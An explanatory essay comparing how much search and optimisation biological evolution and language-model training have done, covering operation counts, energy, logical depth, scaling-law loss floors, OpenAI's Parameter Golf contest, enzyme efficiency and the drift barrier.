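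Ahuja and Schmidt try to avoid counting animals by estimating how many operations the sunlight absorbed by the Earth could have powered at the efficiency of a human body or brain. Their best guesses are 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>37</sup>, with upper limits of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup>. But their method as described leads to a much higher limit. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations from each joule, and a billion years of sunlight at that rate would power 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> operations. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that converting energy to operations may be fundamentally flawed, and their numbers deserve little weight.

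### Operations in training

We can estimate the operations in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and backpropagation triples the work to six operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

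$$6\times(4.9\times10^{10})\times(3.3\times10^{13})\approx 10^{25}\ \text{operations}.$$

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. When a company doesn't publish the size of its model, researchers can estimate the computation from the hardware used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at best, so the total could be at most about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The actual figure would be lower because chips never run at full speed throughout.

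Some other figures are rougher, such as Epoch AI's estimates of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations for training GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 3. For models with no useful published details, Epoch AI infers the computation from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Newer models have probably used more training computation than Grok 4. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If that trend continued, a model trained a year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and training would reach 10<sup>41</sup> operations in about 20 years.

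These figures cover only the final training run. Engineers first run many smaller experiments to choose the architecture and settings, and those experiments are part of the search behind a model. Epoch AI reports a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, while training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. By this comparison, counting experiments could multiply the total by up to about 20, though the two figures come from different companies and OpenAI's covers many projects.

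| Operations counted for evolution | Operations counted for training | Evolution's total divided by training's |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate, 10<sup>41</sup> | Grok 4, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Cotra's estimate, 10<sup>41</sup> | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Cotra's estimate, 10<sup>41</sup> | Grok 4 and 20 times as much for experiments, 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
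| Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | Grok 4 | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's lower best guess, 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> | Grok 4 | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Ten million ancestors with mouse-sized brains, 10<sup>35</sup> | Grok 4 | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| One human brain from birth to age 32, 10<sup>24</sup> | Grok 4 | 0.002 |

Evolution used more operations than training in every row except the last, where training used about 500 times as many as one person's brain. Even that exception is uncertain, because published estimates of the brain's computing speed range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. At the highest estimate, the brain would have used 14,000 times as many operations as Grok 4's training.

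### Births and tokens

Counting each creature as one trial avoids having to convert biology into arithmetic. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived. Almost all of them were bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that these organisms produce 1.7 × 10<sup>30</sup> new cells each year, which over 3.5 billion years would come to 6 × 10<sup>39</sup> cells.

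Animals are much rarer. If a nematode generation takes a month, the nematodes in Cotra's estimate have had about 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> births. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born.

| | Trials | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| All single-celled life | about 6 × 10<sup>39</sup> births | over 10<sup>12</sup> generations, at one a day |
| Nematodes | about 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> births | 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> generations |
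| Our ancestors since the split from chimpanzees, if 100,000 were born per generation | 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> births | 350,000 generations |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens | at least 350,000 updates |

The fairest way to compare how much search each process has done is to count births for evolution and tokens for the model, since each birth or token provides a fraction of a bit of feedback. An elephant's brain performs vastly more operations than a worm's, but selection acts on the same kind of result from both lives, a number of offspring. Counting operations therefore overstates the search done when each test takes more computation. Counting updates or generations understates it, since one update can combine the results from 94 million tokens.

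By this count, life as a whole has done about 10<sup>26</sup> times as much search as DeepSeek's training run. But the run included nearly a thousand times as many trials as there were births among our ancestors since the split from chimpanzees. Evolution therefore leads in total search across the biosphere and in very old lineages, but not in the recent changes that made us human.

Counting births overstates how many different designs evolution has tried. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters in its genome, so there are about 14 million ways to change a single letter. Roughly one new cell in a thousand has a fresh mutation, so it takes about 14 billion births to produce each change once on average. A tablespoon of dense culture contains that many cells. Over billions of years, bacteria have repeated the same simple mutations an enormous number of times.

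Some repeated mutations are useful, because most slightly better variants die out by chance the first time they appear. Training data also repeats, and a model learns little from its billionth example of a common phrase. But each token provides a gradient, which blind mutation would need many trials to match.

### Energy

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules. Christopher Field and colleagues estimated in 1998 that photosynthesis adds about 105 billion tonnes of carbon to living things each year, after subtracting what plants and algae use themselves. As sugar, that much carbon stores about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules. Photosynthesis therefore stores as much energy in nine seconds as Grok 4's training used. If the rate had been the same for 600 million years, life would have used about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> times as much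 energy as the training run.

Energy use is a poor measure of how much searching evolution did, since most of the energy went into growing leaves and wood and keeping cells alive. But it shows how far current computers are from repeating evolution's work by brute force. Grok 4's training took about 2 × 10<sup>-12</sup> joules per operation, roughly a hundred times as much as a brain uses if it performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is Cotra's figure. At Grok 4's efficiency, 10<sup>41</sup> operations would take as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 55,000 years.

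### Why effort is not optimisation

Sorting ten numbers by shuffling them until they are in order takes 3.6 million shuffles on average. An ordinary sorting program needs about 25 comparisons. Both methods produce the same list, so neither result is more optimised than the other, even though shuffling takes over 100,000 times as much work.

Training runs vary in the same way. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

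The gap between training and evolution is even larger. Evolution performed 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, so it used as much computation as Grok 4's training in 50 seconds. Cotra made a similar comparison with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training used less computation than one second of evolution, so if operations determined ability, it should be only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She takes this as a reason to think that engineers can achieve far more per operation than evolution did.

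We can also divide the number of operations by the amount of information they left. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used 10<sup>25</sup> operations and left at most about 10<sup>12</sup> bits of learned structure, or some 10<sup>13</sup> operations per bit. Evolution used 10<sup>41</sup> operations and left at most about 10<sup>13</sup> bits in the genomes of all species, by the highest of the rough estimates, or 10<sup>28</sup> operations per bit. The comparison is crude, because the genomes include those of plants and bacteria, which have no neurons. Still, evolution used 10<sup>16</sup> times as many operations and left at most about ten times as much information. Much of its computation went into maintaining information that genomes already contained.

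Luck also weakens the link between how much computation a process used and what it produced. Shulman and Bostrom note that any species able to ask how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the inhabitants of that planet will see that it evolved there. Evolution on Earth could therefore have used far less computation than it normally takes to produce intelligence, just as a lottery winner may have bought only one ticket.

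### Logical depth

In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the computation that an object actually embodies, which he called logical depth. Among all the programs that could produce the object, we consider only the shortest ones and see how long the fastest of these takes to run. In a simple version, the depth of an object $x$ is

$$D_s(x)=\min\{\,T(p) : p \text{ produces } x \text{ and } |p|\le K(x)+s\,\}.$$

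Here $T(p)$ is the running time of a program $p$, $|p|$ is its length in bits, and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$. The allowance $s$ permits programs slightly longer than the shortest, since the shortest may be extremely slow and a program a few bits longer may be much faster.

A billion zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A billion coin tosses are also shallow, because no program that produces them is much shorter than the list, and printing a list takes little time. Bennett's deeper example is a table of the positions of the Moon and planets over a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves anyone who has it a long calculation.

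Failed trials normally add nothing to a product's depth. Suppose a breeder tests 1,000 random changes to a design at each of 1,000 steps, and keeps the best change each time. If each change takes 100 bits to describe, a program that makes only the successful changes contains 100,000 bits and runs for 1,000 steps. A program that repeats the whole search would also have to list the 999,000 failures, because they are random, and would be about a thousand times longer. The shortest programs therefore skip the failures, so the time spent on them doesn't count towards depth.

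The exception is a search that a short program can repeat exactly. AlphaZero may be an example, because no known program as short as the rules of chess plus its learning procedure produces the same skill much faster. If no such program exists, AlphaZero's games against itself add depth, including the ones it lost.

No general method can find the shortest program for an object, so nobody can calculate the depth of a genome or a model. A program that simply prints the human genome contains about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits and finishes within seconds. The genome is deep only if much shorter programs exist and all of them are slow. The best compression software reduces the genome from 2 bits per letter to about 1.6, so there is no sign yet of a much shorter program. Evolution's 10<sup>41</sup> operations do not help determine whether the genome is deep, because most of them took place in animals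 that left no trace in it.

A program that produces a model by repeating its training run has to include the training text. Even compressed, DeepSeek's text takes up about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, three times as much as the file of weights. A program that simply prints the file is shorter and runs faster.

The requential code of Qiu and colleagues is more promising. If its rate of about 1 bit per parameter holds for larger models, it could describe a model much like DeepSeek's in under 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and decoding that description would take at least as much computation as a normal training run. This suggests that the useful content of a trained model could be deep, but someone might still find an equally short program that runs much faster.

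Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep. Training can therefore add only roughly as much depth to what was already in the text as its 10<sup>25</sup> operations allow. Evolution has had time to produce much deeper objects than that, but we can't tell from the length of its history whether it has.

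## How close each comes to the best possible result

The product of a long search may still have plenty of room for improvement. The optimality gap is the distance between the performance reached and the best performance possible under stated limits. A cyclist who can't go any faster on an old, heavy bicycle has no gap if we hold the bicycle fixed, but a large one if we allow any bicycle. The natural limits for a model are its size, its training computation and the available text, while those for an organism include energy, materials and the time it takes to grow.

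By this measure, the strong form of the claim is false. A sorted list and a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly both achieve the best possible result, so a trained model could at best tie with them. But gradient descent may usually bring its products closer to the best possible result than natural selection does.

### The floor under a model's loss

No predictor can reduce the loss on ordinary text to zero. After "My phone number is", the next digit is almost random to anyone who doesn't know the writer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates this irreducible loss with that of the best possible predictor, which gives every next token its true probability, and shows that neither a larger model nor more training text changes it.

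Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so researchers train many models of different sizes and extrapolate. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the irreducible loss. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69 on the natural-log scale. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the same formula to data from the same experiments and gets 1.82. The choice of fit changes how close a model appears to be to the irreducible loss. Chinchilla, the main model from the 2022 work, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its limited size and data account for 13% of its loss by the original fit, but only 8% by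 the new one.

Such a floor applies only to one collection of text, divided into tokens in one way. Instella-MoE's loss is about 1.7, which would be impossible if 1.82 were the floor for all text. To compare models that use different tokens, researchers add up the surprise in bits and divide the total by the number of bytes in the text. In English, a byte is usually one character.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable loss, or floor, for web pages from August 2026, which most of the tested models were too old to have seen. The central estimate is equivalent to 0.46 bits per byte, within a range of 0.38 to 0.48. A model with 9.7 billion parameters scored 0.64, so between 25% and 42% of its loss was avoidable in principle. Larger models come closer. On a collection of educational web text, the estimated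 floor is 0.593 and the best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, scored 0.638, so about 7% of its loss was avoidable.

These percentages would be different if measured from the start of training. A model that treated all 256 possible bytes as equally likely would score 8 bits per byte. From that starting point, the model with 9.7 billion parameters has covered about 98% of the distance to the central estimate of the floor, but a model with only 14 million parameters has covered 89%.

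The estimated floor also depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on 117 models trained on program code. For these models, the 2022 formula gave a floor of 0.22, whereas a more flexible one gave zero. The flexible formula predicted the losses of three larger training runs to within about 1%, while the older one was off by 1.7% to 3.5%. Despite these better predictions, its floor of zero can't be right, because programmers choose some names and comments arbitrarily.

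The floor also depends on how much preceding text the predictor can use. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that the next token becomes less uncertain as this context grows. Different types of model converge on the same curve, so the decline in uncertainty is a property of the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the 2022 formula to small networks limited to 100 tokens at a time and got a floor of 2.80.

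*On the origin of neural scaling laws* also argues that natural language has no entropy of its own, because no true probability distribution generates it. If so, the floor depends partly on the models and the fit, and a model's distance from it shows only roughly how much better the model could be.

### What Parameter Golf showed

In spring 2026, OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf. The training code and compressed weights had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training had to finish within ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The score was bits per byte on a fixed set of web text held back from training. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, most of whom used AI coding agents. OpenAI checked each score on its record leaderboard by reproducing the entry.

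*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) traces the sources of a 13.6% improvement in the best verified score, which fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte over 43 days. Changing only the test, not the model, lowered the score by 0.032. The original test cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the beginning of each block with almost no context. Overlapping the blocks gave each scored token 960 tokens of context.

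Other participants stored each weight in 6 bits instead of 8, which worked because much of the precision in the weights is redundant. That freed about 4 megabytes for a larger network. Some used longer tokens or ran the same layers several times. In late entries, some participants kept training the network on each part of the test text after scoring it. Others combined the network's predictions with a table of how often short sequences occur, a method decades older than neural language models.

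Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that, among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, those using one version of the frequency table averaged 0.08 bits per byte better than the rest. But the verified record improved by less than 0.01 in the final week, when this technique became prominent. Much of the 0.08 may therefore come from scores that OpenAI had not verified.

Gradient descent can adjust all of a model's parameters without bringing it close to the best possible result for its size and training time. This was true of the original model, and most of the improvement on it came from choices that gradient descent did not make, such as how to store the weights, divide up the text and arrange the layers.

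However, the organisers had deliberately made the original model naive, so its large gap is weak evidence about the models that companies sell. The later record-holders are better evidence. By 23 March, after five days of competition, the best score was about 1.119, and later entries still beat it by more than 5%. Companies tune their models far more carefully than the organisers tuned the starting model, but they can't afford to try thousands of variants at full size. Nobody knows how much lower than 1.058 a 16-megabyte entry could go.

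### Where organisms reach physical limits

Some parts of organisms work about as well as physics allows. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues sent single photons into people's eyes and asked them which of two time intervals each photon had arrived in. When participants were most confident, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

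A rod cell is almost as sensitive as possible, but the eye as a whole is less efficient. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people could see a faint flash when 54 to 148 photons reached the eye, and estimated that the rods absorbed only 5 to 14 of them. The other photons, about nine-tenths of the total, bounced off the eye or missed the light-sensitive molecules.

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, show how common such near-perfect parts are. When the molecule an enzyme acts on is scarce, the reaction rate depends on the enzyme's catalytic efficiency ($k_{cat}/K_M$). That efficiency cannot exceed the rate at which enzymes and molecules meet as they diffuse through water. According to BioNumbers' *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit*, the limit is 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> per molar per second.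 Carbonic anhydrase, which helps blood carry carbon dioxide, reaches about 10<sup>9</sup>.

Most enzymes are far below the limit of efficiency. Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The moderately efficient enzyme*, collected measurements of several thousand enzymes and found a typical efficiency of about 10<sup>5</sup>, a thousand to ten thousand times below the limit. The typical enzyme converts about ten molecules per second.

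The usual explanation is that greater speed would bring little benefit. Suppose a cell takes 100 seconds to make a molecule, and one enzyme accounts for one of those seconds. Making that enzyme ten times faster saves only 0.9 seconds. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* (2014) argues that most enzymes did not need to be faster. Bar-Even and colleagues found some support for this. Enzymes in secondary metabolism, which makes less essential compounds, are about 30 times slower on average than those in central metabolism, where selection for speed should be stronger.

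*How far can you go?* (2026) suggests that many enzymes also reached designs that they could not easily escape. *Harnessing Generative AI to Decode Enzyme Catalysis and Evolution for Enhanced Engineering* (2023) suggests, more optimistically, that many enzymes are still evolving towards higher efficiency, because the sequences to which an AI model of natural proteins assigns higher probability tend to be more active.

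A slow enzyme isn't always a failure of selection. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis has a version of the enzyme chorismate mutase that is unusually weak on its own. *Evolving the naturally compromised chorismate mutase from Mycobacterium tuberculosis to top performance* (2020) reports a 270-fold increase in its efficiency after mutation and selection in the laboratory. But in the bacterium, a partner enzyme makes chorismate mutase more active, and does so less when the cell already has enough of the final products. An enzyme that always worked at full speed would lose this control, so comparing speed alone exaggerates how far the natural enzyme is from the best possible result.

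### The drift barrier and noise in training

As a trait improves, further improvements become so small that natural selection may be unable to favour them reliably, and whether they spread depends mainly on chance. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier.

Take a population of $N$ individuals, each with one copy of a gene. Compared with a mutation that makes no difference, a new variant with advantage $s$ is more likely to take over by a factor of about

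$$\frac{2Ns}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

In a population of 10,000, an advantage of 0.1% makes a variant 20 times as likely to take over as one with no effect on fitness. An advantage of 0.001% makes it only 1.1 times as likely, and an equally small disadvantage makes it 0.9 times as likely. In a population of 100 million, the same 0.001% advantage makes it 2,000 times as likely.

Because harmful mutations are more common than helpful ones, traits can settle well short of the best possible result. Suppose that each of many genes has a good and a bad variant, and that mutation from good to bad is ten times as common as the reverse. If mutations are rare, the ratio of genes with the good variant to genes with the bad one settles at $e^{2Ns}/10$, where $N$ is the population size and $s$ is the good variant's advantage. In a population of 10,000, only 42% of the genes have the good variant if its advantage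 is 0.01%, but nearly all do if its advantage is 0.1%.

Lynch's main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so copying DNA more accurately should help. Yet humans have about 50 times as many copying errors per DNA letter per generation as the bacterium *E. coli*. Lynch attributes this to our smaller effective population, in which selection can't favour the last small improvements in accuracy. In 2012 he, Way Sung and colleagues found that species with larger effective populations generally have lower mutation rates. The comparison depends on counting by generation, since many cell divisions separate a human parent's fertilised egg from the child's.

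The barrier applies to each variant separately, so traits that depend on many genes can still perform well. In Hledík and colleagues' simulation, genomes were well adapted even though chance strongly affected every gene. If a trait drifts far from its best value, selection on all the genes involved becomes stronger and pulls it back.

The sampling noise in training batches puts a similar limit on gradient descent. With a constant step size, the parameters keep moving around the lowest point instead of settling there. For a single parameter with a bowl-shaped loss, the average excess loss is about

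$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4B},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the slope from one example to another, and $B$ is the number of examples in a batch. With a step size of 0.1 and a variance of 1, the excess is 0.025 for batches of one example and 0.00025 for batches of 100. Batch size has much the same role here as population size has in evolution.

Engineers can reduce this noise when it starts to matter. In their own small models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues lowered the step size over the final 20% of training. Many Parameter Golf entries averaged the parameters from many steps, which cancels much of the random movement. The drift barrier is harder to overcome than the noise in training, because a species can't increase its population whenever selection becomes unreliable.

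Some effects of chance remain after the step size is lowered. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested three copies of the 9.7-billion-parameter model, trained with different random choices. Combining their predictions gave a loss 2.4% below the average for a single copy, so each copy made errors that the others did not share. But the combination has three times as many parameters, so this does not prove that one model of the original size could do as well.

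### Is predicting text harder than being human?

Some people infer how capable a model will become from the difficulty of its task. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky responds to the idea that language models like OpenAI's GPTs can't become more intelligent than the people whose writing they are trained on. His example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the page has to work them out from their product, which is practically impossible if they are large enough.

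Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out. Someone may have spent days revising a paragraph that the model has to predict immediately. When a writer makes a mistake, the model's score improves if it predicts that mistake, which may require understanding the writer better than the writer does. Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human.

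The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disagrees in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He points out that human brains also predict what their senses will detect. Without limits on accuracy, that task is just as hard as predicting text, because people can sense the results of almost anything. A physicist analysing data from a particle collider, for example, has to predict the effects of huge numbers of collisions.

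Kulveit also calls the comparison a type error. Predicting text is a task that can be done well or badly, whereas being a human is a level of performance. Comparing their difficulty is like asking whether football is harder than being a good footballer. A meaningful comparison has to set a standard for each task, and even then neither may be clearly harder. GPT-4, for example, predicted internet text better than people could, but it could not do everything that a typical human does.

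Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. The example of the prime numbers shows that this is true, and Kulveit accepts that improvement beyond the human level would still lead to better performance on the task. But the same is true of many human tasks, which a more intelligent person can usually do better.

The narrower claim shows that human ability doesn't limit what training can achieve, but not how far any model has got. Another commenter imagines a game of rock, paper, scissors in which players see an encrypted version of their opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who chooses at random, with no optimisation at all, still wins a third of the games. The commenter suspects that perfect genetic fitness is harder to reach than perfect prediction, and that predicting text as well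 as GPT-4 is much easier than doing the human task as well as a human.

If we measure optimisation by the optimality gap, a harder task makes a model count as less optimised, because raising the best possible score widens the gap for a given level of performance. The prime numbers also show why the floor from a scaling law may not be the true limit. A predictor with unlimited computation could work out the primes and predict them perfectly. Models of any practical size can't do this for large primes, so a floor extrapolated from their losses is set as if those primes were random. A model could be very close to that floor and still far from the best possible predictor.

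### One fixed objective or many changing ones

The argument for the strong form also depends on the premise that a single fixed objective leads to more optimisation than many changing ones. A moving target does keep a population further from the best possible result. Suppose that in each generation a population closes 10% of its distance to the best trait value, which then moves one unit further away. The population will end up about ten units behind, however long it evolves. If the best value had stayed still, the distance would have shrunk almost to zero.

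But a target that changes in response to the search can help. In 1990 the computer scientist Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. His best network for 16 numbers needed 65 comparisons. When he also evolved the test lists, favouring those the networks failed to sort, the best network needed 61, one more than the best anyone had found. The evolving tests kept exposing the networks' current weaknesses, which made the search less likely to get stuck on a mediocre design.

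Organisms put similar pressure on each other. In 2010 Steve Paterson and colleagues reported that a virus's genome changed much faster when the bacteria it infected could also evolve than when the bacteria stayed the same. This is good evidence that changing rivals speed up evolution, but it does not show that the virus came closer to the best possible design, because much of the change may only have offset the bacteria's new defences.

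For language models, the benefit of a single objective, such as predicting code, depends partly on how much data is available. In another 234 training runs, Luo and colleagues mixed ordinary language with program code. A moderate amount of ordinary language made the models better at predicting code when code was scarce, but worse when there was more code and computation.

Training after the prediction stage can undo some of what a model learned. When a well-calibrated model gives tokens a probability of 70%, those tokens come next about 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to improve the calibration of 45 models with corrections based only on the models' own predictions. This lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, so they found little room for improvement, though their corrections may have missed some errors. By contrast, OpenAI reported in 2023 that later training had made GPT-4's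 calibration error about ten times larger on a set of multiple-choice questions.

Companies accept such losses because later training makes models better at following instructions and solving problems. A chatbot therefore has no single distance from the best possible result, and neither does an animal whose ancestors adapted to one habitat before moving to another.
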